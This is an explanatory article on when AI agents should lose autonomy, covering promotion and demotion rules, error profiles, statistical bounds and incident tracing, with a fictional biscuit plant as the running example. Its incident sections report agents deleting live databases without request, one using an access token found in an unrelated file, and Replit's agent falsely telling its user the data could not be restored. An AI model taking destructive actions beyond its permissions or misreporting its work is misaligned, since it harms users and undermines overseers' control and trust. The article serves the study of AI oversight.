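# When an AI agent should lose autonomy: quality events, error drift and process changes

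## How AI agents gain and lose autonomy

An AI agent is a software system, built around one or more AI models, that takes actions as well as producing text. For example, it may query a database, edit a file or change the status of a pallet in a warehouse system. The organisation that uses an agent sets its autonomy level, which is how much the agent may do before a person checks its work. Some organisations start an agent under close review and loosen the review as its record improves. Moving an agent to less review for one defined task is called a promotion, and moving it back to more review is called a demotion.

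Demoting an agent is hard to arrange after it has made a bad mistake. The people responsible have a schedule to keep, and if the agent had worked well for months, they may well disagree about whether the mistake was a fluke. They can settle the question in advance by writing down a demotion trigger, which is a condition that lowers the agent's autonomy level as soon as it is met.

### Autonomy as a permission for one task

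Researchers do not agree on what counts as an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) gives two company definitions. OpenAI's is "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's requires a language model that directs its own process and use of tools. For demotion, this difference matters much less than the fact that the software's output can take effect before anyone has looked at it.

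Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user. They treat it as a choice developers make separately from what the agent can do. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult someone before every step, while a simple agent that runs calculations all day with nobody watching has high autonomy.

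*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents at the oil company ExxonMobil that each operate one level of autonomy below what their builders think they could handle. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling-sensor data. Zheng and colleagues judge it able to run the whole job alone, but the company keeps it under supervision because a badly chosen repair job can corrupt downstream data systems. The other answers engineers' questions about oil-field operations. It could do more, but it only advises because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down the well. Zheng and colleagues add that an organisation may move an agent back down if operating conditions change, without reassessing its capability. This principle is useful because nobody has to prove that the agent has become worse before withdrawing a permission, but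 the paper gives no figures for when to do so.

The permission belongs to a task, not to the agent as a whole, because the agent's error rate, the harm an error can do and the ease of checking all vary from task to task. *HAIF* (Bara, 2026) illustrates this with an invented six-person software team. The team reviews only a sample of the unit tests (small automatic checks on code) that its AI tools write, but a person reviews every piece of interface code before it ships. A developer stays in charge of a script that touches live customer data, and the team bars AI from the security review. A good record on unit tests is weak evidence that an AI tool will do the other jobs well. Under Bara's rules, an AI system starts as unproven on any type of task it has never done, however capable it is in general.

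### What the scales describe

Graduated scales are older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for the remote control of undersea machines, and lists the levels of driving automation among the descendants. For agents it adopts the five-level scale of Feng and colleagues, who name each level after the role left to the user:

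- **Operator.** The user plans and drives the work, and the agent helps on request.
- **Collaborator.** User and agent plan together and divide the work, and the user can take over the agent's part at any time.
- **Consultant.** The agent plans and carries out the work. It asks the user for preferences and expertise, and the user can pause it or request changes but may have no way to take over directly.
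- **Approver.** The agent turns to the user only when it cannot proceed, for instance because it lacks a password or needs a signature on a consequential action.
- **Observer.** The user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and has no other control.

In their running example, a user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The agent and the request stay the same, and only the user's role changes. When the user is an operator, the agent suggests search terms while the user reads. When the user is an observer, the agent searches, analyses the data and hands over a finished report.

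A scale of this kind lists the levels of autonomy an organisation can choose from. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, point out that this scale and earlier ones for robots have no rule for moving an agent between levels. The criticism is slightly too strong, because Feng and colleagues also propose "autonomy certificates", in which an outside body states the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its technical specification and its environment. A change to either can invalidate the certificate, and the developer must then apply again, though minor updates may get a quicker review. The certificates therefore provide a rule for withdrawing permission when the agent or its environment changes, but leave open what should happen when an unchanged agent starts to make mistakes.

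### HAIF, a scheme with rules for both directions

Bara's Human–AI Integration Framework (HAIF), intended for project teams that work in short planning cycles, has rules for errors. Before handing over a task, the team rates how well defined it is, how easily someone can verify the result, how serious an error would be and how well the AI has done on that type of task. These four ratings determine the starting tier.

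| Tier | What the AI does | What people check | Minimum cycles before promotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Assisted | Supports a person who does the work | Everything, as part of doing it | 3 |
| 2, Supervised | Produces the output | Every output, before delivery | 5 |
| 3, Autonomous, monitored | Produces the output | A sample afterwards, plus automated checks | 8 |
| 4, Autonomous, bounded | Works independently within set limits | The limits, exceptions and periodic audits | none (top tier) |

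The cycle counts are minimums. During those cycles, the agent must also keep its error rate below the tier's threshold and make no critical errors, and the team must confirm that it has enough people to do the checking the next tier requires. Climbing from the bottom tier to the top takes at least 16 cycles, or 32 weeks with the two-week cycles in Bara's example.

An agent moves to a lower tier at once if it makes a critical error, if its error rate exceeds the threshold for two consecutive cycles, or if the team is found to no longer have enough capacity to validate its output. Any team member may trigger the demotion without formal approval. Bara makes promotion slow and demotion fast to counteract the tendency to delegate too much too soon. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) allows for the same asymmetry and adds hysteresis, a stricter standard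 for regaining a level than for keeping it.

The rule about capacity is the least obvious of these and perhaps the best. It doesn't depend on the agent's performance. If the two people who do the sampling are off sick, the agent may be working as well as ever, but nobody would know if its work got worse.

Bara acknowledges that no team has tested HAIF in the field and calls the cycle counts, sampling rates and error limits reasoned estimates that still need calibration. Counting cycles is also a weak test of reliability when few outputs are checked. In one two-week cycle, the invented software team samples two of the AI's unit tests and finds both correct, but a faulty test outside the sample turns up when the developers later put the code together. Two correct results are almost no evidence of reliability, since an agent that got one test in three wrong would still pass a sample of two about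 44% of the time. Eight cycles would be weak evidence for the top tier if the team checked two outputs in each, but strong evidence if it checked hundreds. The demotion rule also relies on counting cycles, so with two-week cycles, an agent whose error rate jumps today keeps its tier for about a month unless it makes a critical error or a colleague steps in.

Weber and Taneja use a similar asymmetry. A person must authorise each promotion, but the software demotes the agent automatically when reviewers correct its work too often or when new inputs look too unlike the old ones. They also note that in any scheme built on human corrections, a low correction rate may mean that the agent is good or that the reviewer has stopped looking carefully, and they recommend occasionally planting known errors to find out which. Their evidence is a small pilot, with 40 to 60 prompts in each condition and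 another AI model as the judge. It tested whether a change of method could restore the quality of answers on unfamiliar topics, but did not test the demotion rule.

### How autonomy grows without rules

Where nobody sets up gates like these, autonomy can grow by habit. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how often users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, use full auto-approval instead of the default, which is to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

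Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops. Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a change of method, in which new users check each step before it happens, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong.

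That seems plausible to me as a description, but the data allow for other explanations.

Manual approval is the default, so part of the rise may come from people getting round to changing the setting. People who reach 750 sessions liked the tool enough to stay, and they may have been more trusting from the start. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder work, which would itself lead to more interruptions. The figures come from one company's product and mostly from software work, where a user can run the code to see whether it works, a check that isn't available for products such as biscuits.

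The loosening is not necessarily a mistake. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. But an intervention corrects one piece of work and does not by itself change what the agent is allowed to do next time. A factory that relied on this kind of oversight could correct the agent many times without ever reducing its autonomy.

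### The biscuit plant and its three triggers

The running example is a fictional biscuit plant that produces about 100 lots a day. Someone must decide whether to release each lot to customers or hold it for investigation. An AI agent reads the lot's records, such as oven temperatures, moisture readings, metal-detector logs and label checks, and answers either "release" or "hold". A wrong release can put a defective product on the shelves, while a wrong hold ties up good biscuits and wastes a technician's time.

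The plant uses three autonomy levels. At the lowest, *advise*, the agent makes a recommendation and a quality technician decides. At the next, *act after approval*, the agent prepares the release or hold and carries it out once the technician approves. At the highest, *act with sampled review*, the agent's decisions take effect immediately and the technician checks a sample of them afterwards. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) has nearly the same three levels, called advisory, supervised and monitored, for agents that repair computer networks.

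The labour saving comes from the highest level, and so does most of the risk. Bara suggests a 20% sample for teams with no history to rely on. At that rate the technician would check about 20 lots a day instead of 100, and a wrongly released lot would have a four-in-five chance of leaving the plant without the technician checking it. *Industrial Agentic AI* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that people generally keep the final confirmation of safety-critical decisions when expert-level agents work in factories. By that standard the plant's highest level is bold, and the plant needs a dependable way to return the agent to a lower level.

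The plant therefore writes down three kinds of demotion trigger:

- **A traceable error:** the records link an error of a kind the plant has listed to a particular decision or omission of the agent.
- **An error profile outside its band:** the agent's error rates, listed by type and severity, leave the promotion band, the range that justified the promotion.
- **A step change:** a dated change to the equipment, the recipe or the agent's own model removes the grounds for thinking that earlier results still apply.

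Suppose the agent makes 2,000 decisions over 20 working days, and one of them releases a lot of milk biscuits in packs that do not declare milk. The lot could put a customer with a milk allergy in hospital. But one error in 2,000 decisions is a rate of 0.05%, which is below any sensible limit on the overall error rate, and nothing in the plant has changed, so a trigger based on process changes would not fire either. Only a trigger that responds to a single event would catch the error.

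Suppose the flour arrives slightly damper each week through the autumn. The agent used to release one soft lot a week and now releases three. Each soft lot causes only a minor complaint, and nobody would demote an agent over any one of them. This is drift, a change over time without a known, dated cause. Someone can detect it only by counting errors over many lots and comparing the rate with the earlier one.

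When the plant starts up a new oven, the agent has made no errors with it, because it has not yet made any decisions about its biscuits. Triggers based on errors can fire only after the agent has made errors and someone has noticed them, which could take hundreds of lots if reviewers check only a sample. The agent's evaluation history, the record of checked decisions its promotion was based on, covers only biscuits from the old oven. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* has a rule that evidence valid when recorded does not automatically remain applicable. Ren and colleagues make a similar point about maintenance, where an old fault case helps only if one considers the equipment and operating conditions it came from.

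HAIF's demotion rules cover the mislabelled milk biscuits and, given enough checked lots, the damp flour, but not the oven. Bara links model drift to a reassessment of the tier when comparing HAIF with other methods, but the conditions for demotion do not include a new machine, a changed recipe or a new model version. *Soei* (2026), a scheme for coding agents, comes closer to covering such changes. It demotes an agent automatically when repeated tests or production results push a quality measure past its limit, and its example is a model upgrade that makes the measure worse. The upgrade alone does not trigger demotion, which is reasonable where a team can rerun its tests before putting the new model to work. The biscuit plant could test a new model in the same way, using the records of old lots, but it has no such records for a newly installed oven.

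## The error profile and the band an agent is promoted on

A demotion trigger based on errors has to compare the agent's current error rate with the rate in the record used to promote it. If the biscuit plant recorded only that its agent was right 97.6% of the time, it can set a trigger for accuracy below that figure, but not for a rise in soft biscuits reaching customers, because nobody counted the soft lots separately.

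The plant therefore needs a full error profile that sorts errors into three classes. A false hold stops a sound lot. A minor false release lets through a lot that would disappoint customers, for example because the biscuits are soft or broken. A critical false release lets through a lot that could injure someone, such as one with an undeclared allergen or a metal fragment. Severity depends on what could happen to the customer, so misreading a single character of a label code can be a critical error.

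### What the promotion record holds

Suppose the agent has worked for ten days at *act after approval*, and a technician has checked all 1,000 of its decisions. The plant is considering a promotion to *act with sampled review*, and its record looks like this:

| Entry | Biscuit plant |
|---|---|
| Errors by type and severity | 20 false holds, 4 minor false releases (2 soft lots, 2 with broken biscuits), no critical false releases |
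| Decisions checked | 1,000, which is every lot from 10 working days |
| Method of checking | A technician examines the lot's records and a sample of biscuits; the system logs the agent's answer before anyone changes it |
| Subgroups | Separate counts for each line, product and shift |
| Promotion scope | Two production lines, the current recipes and sensors, one version of the agent |

The promotion scope can be short if it is specific. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) gives an example for a coding agent. The example lists the autonomy tier, the permitted actions (such as reading, analysing, drafting and proposing code changes) and the controls, including human approval before a change goes live. The claim lapses after one month, or earlier if the model, its tools or the controls change materially.

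The plant should count errors in what the agent proposed, because approvals can be misleading. If a technician corrects every proposal before approving it, the approval rate is 100%, although the agent would make the same errors if it acted alone. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore separately counts proposals approved without changes, for each type of action and autonomy level. It cites a practitioner's suggestion to promote at about 95% unmodified approvals, but notes that the practitioner reports no measurement to support that figure. It also warns that when one person does all the reviewing, the record measures the reviewer and the system together. Bara would have the plant also log review times and false acceptances, which helps separate the two.

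The checked decisions must also resemble the ones the agent will make alone. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) tests the answers that a release rule would let through. In its pilot, software assigns each task a release threshold at random, and an expert marks the answer if it passes. If a technician instead checked only the lots that looked odd, the error rate would be a poor guide to how the agent handles ordinary lots.

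### Upper bounds for the biscuit plant

The observed error rates are 2.0% for false holds, 0.4% for minor false releases and zero for critical ones. The true rates could be higher, because another 1,000 lots would have produced slightly different counts. The one-sided 95% upper bound for each type of error is the true rate above which a record this good or better would occur less than 5% of the time.

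The calculation is simplest when there are no errors. If the true error rate is *p* and the decisions are independent, the chance of no errors in *n* decisions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the bound. For 1,000 decisions it is about 0.3%, since 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The rule of three approximates the bound as 3/*n*. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −2.996.

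When there are some errors, the plant finds the error rate at which the chance of that many *or fewer* is 5%. That rate is about 0.9% for 4 minor false releases and about 2.9% for 20 false holds. These are exact binomial bounds. The more familiar method, which adds and subtracts a multiple of the standard error, doesn't work here because it gives a range of zero to zero when there are no errors. NIST's *Confidence intervals*, from the US standards institute's statistics handbook, describes the exact method for samples with very few failures. In its example, 4 defective items in a sample of 20 give a 90% confidence interval of about 7% to 40%. This leaves 5% in each tail, so the upper limit is also a one-sided 95% bound.

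Short records give very weak bounds on an agent's failure rate. In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) apply the calculation to a common promotion rule, ten approvals in a row without a rejection. (They also wrote *The Digital Apprentice*, and their company makes the permission software the paper describes.) Ten clean approvals cannot rule out a true failure rate of 25.9%. An agent needs 29 clean decisions to rule out rates above 10%, 59 for rates above 5% and 149 for rates above 2%. They caution that 25.9% is not the chance that the next action fails. If every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand, that chance would be 1 in 12.

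A count of zero also depends on how hard people looked. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the harms of medical treatments, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harms, how many patients they followed, and for how long. If the plant's technician catches only 80% of critical errors, the bound rises from 0.3% to about 0.37%. ASTM (2023), a standards body, allows for such misclassification in its rules for upper bounds, provided the rate is reliably known.

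The plant's count of zero critical defects released also doesn't show how many lots with critical defects the agent had to catch. Suppose that of the 1,000 lots, 950 were sound, 47 had a minor defect and 3 had a critical one. The agent released 4 of the 47 lots with minor defects, a miss rate of 8.5% with an upper bound of about 18%. It held all 3 lots with critical defects, but with so few lots, its true miss rate could still be as high as 63%. The figure of 0.3% per lot is low mainly because the plant makes few dangerous lots, and it would rise if the plant made more. The plant can learn much more by altering the records of old lots to include critical defects and giving them to the agent. If the agent held 59 out of 59, the upper bound on its miss rate for such records would fall below 5%.

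### How a better accuracy figure can hide more harm

Suppose a moisture sensor slowly starts to read too dry. Sound lots that the agent used to hold as possibly soft now look fine, but so do some lots that really are soft. The plant assigns 1 harm point to a false hold, 10 to a minor false release and 1,000 to a critical false release.

| | At promotion | After the sensor drifts |
|---|---|---|
| False holds in 1,000 decisions | 20 | 6 |
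| Minor false releases | 4 | 12 |
| Critical false releases | 0 | 0 |
| Total errors | 24 | 18 |
| Accuracy | 97.6% | 98.2% |
| Harm points | 60 | 126 |

Total errors have fallen by a quarter, but the harm has more than doubled. A manager who saw only the accuracy figure might give the agent more autonomy.

Some published schemes have this weakness. *The CASE Framework* (2026) sets a target success rate and derives an error budget, the number of failures the target allows. It counts policy breaches, cost overruns and other failures together, and gives the agent more autonomy while enough of the budget remains and less as it runs out. With a target of 97.5%, the plant's budget would be 25 errors per 1,000 decisions. If every error counted equally, the agent would have one error left at promotion and seven left after the sensor drifted. The correction rate in Weber and Taneja's promotion test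 would improve too, although they also score quality on six separate dimensions so that a fall in one stays visible.

Weighting errors by severity helps, but the result depends heavily on the weights. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) weights rule violations by agents at 0.25, 0.5 or 1 according to severity, so four low-severity violations count as much as one of the highest severity. That would be much too lenient on severe errors in a plant where the worst error can put someone in hospital. The paper leaves safety out of its overall reliability score, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% could otherwise get a good average.

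It is safer to give each error type its own limit, so that doing better on one cannot make up for exceeding the limit on another. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses this kind of rule to decide whether an agent may adopt a change to itself. One failed test on a protected measure blocks the change, even if the main score improves substantially.

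### From bounds to a band

The plant can now set a promotion band for each type of error, starting with a tolerable rate that depends on the harm the error does. The plant's technicians have time to clear four false holds a day, so at 100 lots a day the tolerable rate is 4%. Its supermarket contracts allow minor defects in one lot out of a hundred, which gives a rate of 1%. The plant will accept one critical false release in ten years, which at about 25,000 lots a year is one in 250,000 lots.

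| Error type | Observed rate | 95% upper bound | Tolerable rate | Does the record support promotion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False hold | 2.0% | 2.9% | 4% | Yes |
| Minor false release | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1% | Yes, narrowly |
| Critical false release | 0% | 0.3% | 0.0004% | No |

For promotion, the upper bound, and not just the observed rate, has to be below the tolerable rate. If the agent had made 5 minor false releases instead of 4, it would have failed, because the bound would be just over 1% even though the observed rate would be only half the tolerable rate.

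The margin between the observed rate and the limit also makes it less likely that the agent is demoted by chance. Suppose the plant set the limit for minor false releases at 0.5%, just above the observed rate. An agent whose true rate stayed at 0.4% would still exceed the limit in about 21% of batches of 1,000 decisions. With a limit of 1%, this would happen in about 0.3% of batches. But a wide margin also makes real changes harder to detect. If damp flour raises the number of soft lots released from one a week to three, the rate of minor false releases doubles from 0.4% to 0.8%, which is still inside the band. If the plant wants to react sooner, it needs a separate, tighter limit for soft lots.

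A lower limit for false holds is also useful. The promotion record gives a one-sided 95% lower bound of about 1.3%. A rate below that should prompt the technician to check more releases, but it is not a reason to demote the agent. In the sensor example, false holds fell to 0.6%, which would have pointed the technician towards the soft lots.

The plant must set these limits before it sees the agent's results, or it will be tempted to set them to fit whatever the agent achieved. For this reason, *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* bases its margins on the requirements of the application. PIC/S's *Annex 22*, a draft text on AI in medicine manufacturing, calls for acceptance criteria to be approved before testing, with different criteria for different subgroups where necessary.

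### Small subgroups

Even a thousand decisions can leave few in each subgroup when the plant divides them by product, shift or line. Suppose only 60 of the lots were milk biscuits and the agent made no errors on them. The rule of three applies to subgroups too, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains for side effects in patients of a particular age or gender. The upper bound on the error rate for milk biscuits is about 5%, more than the plant tolerates for any type of error. For 25 lots from the night shift on one line, also with no errors, it is about 11%.

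The plant can combine subgroups if it has good reason to think the agent's task is the same in each, for example if two lines have identical ovens and sensors. Otherwise it can promote the agent only for the products with enough data, and keep full review for milk biscuits until their record is long enough. It takes 299 clean decisions to bring a bound below 1%. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a method for deciding whether an AI system may operate. Its principle that an unresolved claim never counts as safe fits this case.

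Promoting an agent in many subgroups at once raises the chance of a wrong promotion, because each 95% bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low. Taneja and Weber calculate that an organisation applying their rule separately to 100 combinations of action and resource should expect about five wrong promotions. That is close to the worst case, in which every true failure rate is at the limit, but even a few wrong promotions matter if one of them is for a product with an allergen.

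### Repeated looks at the record

Managers who want an agent promoted may keep checking until the figures look good enough. If the agent's true error rate is exactly at the limit and each check uses a separate batch with a 5% chance of wrongly passing it, the agent has a 23% chance of passing at least once in five checks. The plant can avoid this by deciding beforehand how many times it will check and dividing the 5% among the checks. With five checks at 1% each, 1,000 decisions without an error give an upper bound on the error rate of 0.46%, instead of the 0.3% from a single check at 5%.

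Rules that require an unbroken run of successes have this problem in a less obvious form. In Taneja and Weber's scheme, a rejection resets the count to zero and the agent tries again. They calculate that an agent with a true failure rate of 5% needs an average of 392 approvals to reach 59 in a row. The run of 59 was meant to screen out such an agent, but with unlimited attempts the agent will eventually pass. By the same formula, an agent that fails 10% of the time would pass after about 5,000 approvals on average, which would take ten weeks at the biscuit plant. A run of 59 is good evidence only if the plant limits the number of attempts.

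### Dependent decisions and the effective sample size

All these bounds assume that decisions are independent, but in a factory they come in clusters. If the agent assesses one lot three times because someone corrects the lot's paperwork, the assessments are closer to one piece of evidence than to three. A faulty sensor can affect every decision on a shift.

Taneja and Weber had the same problem in their data. They found 705 add-ons for AI agents that passed a registry's safety screening but contained instructions for the agent to do something many operators forbid. One publisher produced 506 of them, so they present the finding as 135 independent publishers rather than 705 independent decisions.

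The effective sample size is the number of independent decisions that would carry as much information as the clustered ones. For clusters of equal size, it is approximately

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

where *n* is the number of decisions, *m* is the number in each cluster and *r* is the correlation between errors in the same cluster. The plant's 1,000 decisions come from 20 shifts of 50 lots. With a correlation of only 0.05, the effective sample size is about 290, and the bound for critical false releases rises from 0.3% to about 1%. If all decisions on a shift were right or wrong together, the plant would have just 20 independent observations and a bound of about 14%.

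The plant cannot estimate how critical errors cluster from a record that contains none. It can look at the false holds instead, and if 12 of the 20 came from one shift, it should not treat the decisions as independent. It can also spread its checks over more shifts. Checking 10 lots from each of 100 shifts takes the technician the same effort as checking 50 lots from each of 20, but with the same correlation it raises the effective sample size to about 690.

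### Rare and severe errors

The table of tolerable rates raises a serious objection to the whole approach. Even if the plant shows that the rate of critical false releases is below 0.3%, it could still release up to 75 dangerous lots a year. To show that the rate is below one in 250,000, the plant would need about 750,000 independent decisions without a critical error. That would take 30 years, and the recipes, the ovens and the agent would all have changed long before then.

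The objection is correct, and more of the same data does not resolve it. It also applies to technicians, since none has handled 750,000 lots without an error. But technicians differ from one another and from day to day, while an agent is likely to repeat the same mistake on every lot with the same misleading record.

One answer is to require approval permanently for the most dangerous actions. Taneja and Weber's software divides agents' actions into 33 classes, 13 of which always need approval, including deleting code repositories and changing access rights. Bara's scheme also keeps a task under full review, however good the AI's record, when an error could have serious legal, financial or safety consequences. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) describes a more general limit. Whoever grants an agent its authority sets a ceiling on it at that moment, and later evidence of good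 performance can't raise that ceiling. The ceiling therefore still limits what the agent can do if the evidence turns out to be wrong.

Nobody knows which releases are critical until someone checks them, but the plant can require approval for the lots where a critical error is most likely, such as the first lots after a recipe change, when the wrong packs may still be on the line. The technician might then approve ten lots a day and sample the rest.

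The other answer is to limit the harm an error can do. Srivastava breaks the expected loss from a failure into three factors: the probability of the failure, the probability that it then leads to harm, and the severity of that harm. The agent's record is evidence only about the first factor, but the plant can reduce the second. For example, it can install a barcode scanner that compares every pack with the recipe and blocks mismatched lots, whatever the agent decides. If the scanner misses fewer than 1% of the mislabelled lots that the agent releases, the bound on such lots reaching customers falls from 0.3% to 0.003%, or less than one a year.

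The plant can test the scanner's miss rate in an afternoon, unlike the agent's real-world rate of critical errors. It can run 299 deliberately mislabelled packs past the scanner, and if the scanner stops all of them, the 95% bound on its miss rate is below 1%. The scanner and the agent must not take their recipe information from the same database, since one wrong entry would then defeat both. Even with a good scanner, the upper bound on the rate of dangerous lots is several times higher than one in ten years, so the plant still requires the technician's approval after recipe changes.

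## Demotion after an error traced to the agent

Suppose a customer bites on a piece of metal in a biscuit from a lot the agent released. The plant has to find the other affected lots and decide whether to lower the agent's autonomy level. That decision depends on what the agent did with this lot and whether it would do the same again, so the error rates in the promotion record are little help.

### Quality events and traceable errors

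Manufacturers already have procedures for such a complaint because it is a quality event, a documented failure of a product, process or record that the organisation must investigate. Deviations, nonconformances and recalls are also quality events. A deviation is a departure from a written procedure or process limit, such as an oven that runs too cool for an hour. A nonconformance is a product or material that misses its specification. In a recall, the manufacturer takes back products it has sold.

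Most quality events have nothing to do with the agent, and the plant can trace an error to the agent only if it has kept the right records. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim*, examine what an organisation must prove to its insurer after its AI system causes a loss. They distinguish between reconstructing the event and reconstructing the state of the AI system at the time. At the biscuit plant, the first would establish how the metal got into the dough and when the lot left. The second would establish what the agent had read and what it was allowed to do. The plant needs five kinds of record for this:

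- the lot's genealogy, meaning the ingredients, machines and times that went into it, and where it was sent
- the inputs the agent saw, saved as they stood at that moment, since someone may correct the paperwork later
- the agent's version, including its model, instructions and settings
- the agent's answer and the change it made in the warehouse system
- any human approval, with the name of the approver and what was on their screen

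The last item needs the most detail. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) points out that a log can contain dozens of approved steps even though nobody approved the outcome they led to. A technician might approve a correction to a lot's paperwork in the morning and the lot's release in the afternoon without seeing that the correction removed the reason for holding it.

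The model's supplier may hold some of these records. Leung and colleagues recommend a contract that requires the supplier to keep them and hand them over after an incident. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) suggests storing the inputs and outputs of every component, and keeping them longer where incidents could be severe. Customers can keep biscuits for months, so a plant that deletes its logs after 30 days won't be able to trace many complaints.

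### Tracing one bad lot

Using the lot code on the customer's pack, the plant traces the biscuits to line 2 on a Tuesday afternoon, and the metal in them to a broken wire in a flour sieve. The plant first stops every other lot made with flour from that sieve. It then looks at the agent, which released the biscuits but did not cause the contamination.

Every hour, an operator passes a metal test piece through the detector on each line. If the detector misses it, the plant must hold every lot packed since the last successful test. The technician compares the log the agent read with the actual condition of the detector, and could reach any of four findings:

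| Finding | What happened | Agent's level | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent caused the release | The log showed a failed test, and the agent released the lot anyway | Demote at once | The agent's instructions or software |
| The agent contributed | The log showed a failed test. A technician's note, "retested, fine", was about another line, but the agent applied it to this lot | Demote at once | Require notes to name the line |
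| The agent failed to catch the problem | The log showed only passed tests, but the detector had rejected no packs all day, when it normally rejects several | Count towards a limit | Have the agent check the number of rejects |
| The agent acted correctly on a wrong reading | The operator used too large a test piece, so a weak detector passed, and nothing in the log looked unusual | Leave unchanged, with no error counted | Replace the test piece and fix the detector |

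When the agent misapplies a technician's note, it shares responsibility with whoever wrote the note. The plant should still demote the agent, because sharing responsibility does not make it less likely to misread the next note.

The missing rejects are a harder case. If the agent's instructions told it to check them, the omission is as serious as ignoring a failed test, and the plant should demote the agent at once. If they didn't, the plant might tolerate one such miss a year and demote the agent on the second. Hindsight can distort this judgement, because the missing rejects look obvious to anyone who knows about the metal. To test for this, the plant can mix the lot's records with those of ordinary lots and give them to two technicians who don't know the outcome. If they also release the lot, the plant probably needs to fix the instructions more than the agent.

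When the detector is at fault, the agent keeps its autonomy level, but a technician should examine every lot that depends on that detector until it works.

These rules apply to critical errors. If the defect were soft biscuits, an error by the agent would count as one minor false release towards the 1% limit.

The plant also needs to know where the agent went wrong. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the failing step as the earliest one whose error ultimately causes the failure, and notes that an investigator can name the right agent but the wrong step. Naming the right agent is enough for a demotion, but to repair the agent, the plant must know whether it fetched the wrong log or misread the right one.

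The plant can test whether the misleading note contributed to the error by running the agent again. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes software that reruns a single step of a failed task many times and measures how often the outcome changes. The plant could give the agent the original records 30 times, then the same records without the note 30 times. If the agent often releases the lot with the note and never without it, the note is very likely part of the cause.

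*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of comparison to publicly reported incidents. In one, from July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database. According to the report, the deletion happened because development work shared a database with the live site. The researchers built an offline copy of that setup and a second copy that used a temporary database for tests. Current models wiped the live records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 sessions without it. This shows that the shared database can cause such a deletion, though the researchers could not see the company's logs.

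A few clean reruns do not show that an agent has stopped making a mistake. If it repeats the mistake in a quarter of runs, three reruns will all be clean 42% of the time. Wang and colleagues calculate that even after 30 clean runs, the upper bound on the error rate is about 11%.

### What the PocketOS records could show

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings. PocketOS's founder, Crane, published an account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Abdelwahab gave the hosting company Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

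The agent, which ran in the coding tool Cursor on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test copy of the system when it encountered a login credential mismatch. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway that held the live database. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

Crane and Abdelwahab print the same command and agree that the agent sent it without anyone asking for a deletion. They also agree on two contributing causes. The token gave access to far more than its intended job required, and Railway's API deleted volumes immediately, although its website allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion. The agent therefore caused the deletion, and the other two faults made it much worse.

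This attribution depended on knowing what happened on the customer's side. Abdelwahab writes that Railway's system treated the request like any other authenticated command, so someone with only Railway's records might not have known that an agent sent it. The biscuit plant can avoid this problem by giving the agent its own login, so nobody confuses its releases with a technician's.

The records do not establish why the agent did it. When Crane asked, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test system, and it listed the safety rules it had broken. Crane presents this as a confession. But the model produced the explanation afterwards, in response to a question, and it may not describe what led to the deletion. Anyone can compare the list of rules with the project's settings, but nobody can check the guess in the same way. Replit's agent gave its user a false account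 after the 2025 deletion, telling him that the data could not be restored. A company spokesperson called this a hallucination in IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*

Another possible explanation is that the volume had the same name in the test and live systems, as Aquino (2026) reports in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*. That might have caused a mix-up, but the command identified the volume by a unique code, so the shared name alone doesn't establish the cause.

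The first account also overstated the damage. Thirty hours after the deletion, Crane believed his newest usable backup was three months old, but Railway later recovered the data. The two sides still disagreed about whether customers could have created a token with narrower access.

The agent can be demoted before any of these open questions is answered, because it was clear from the start that it had taken a destructive action nobody requested.

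### One error and the estimated error rate

A single error changes the estimated error rate very little. Suppose the biscuit plant begins with a uniform prior, which treats every possible rate of critical errors as equally likely before any data come in. After *s* errors in *n* decisions, the mean estimate is

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

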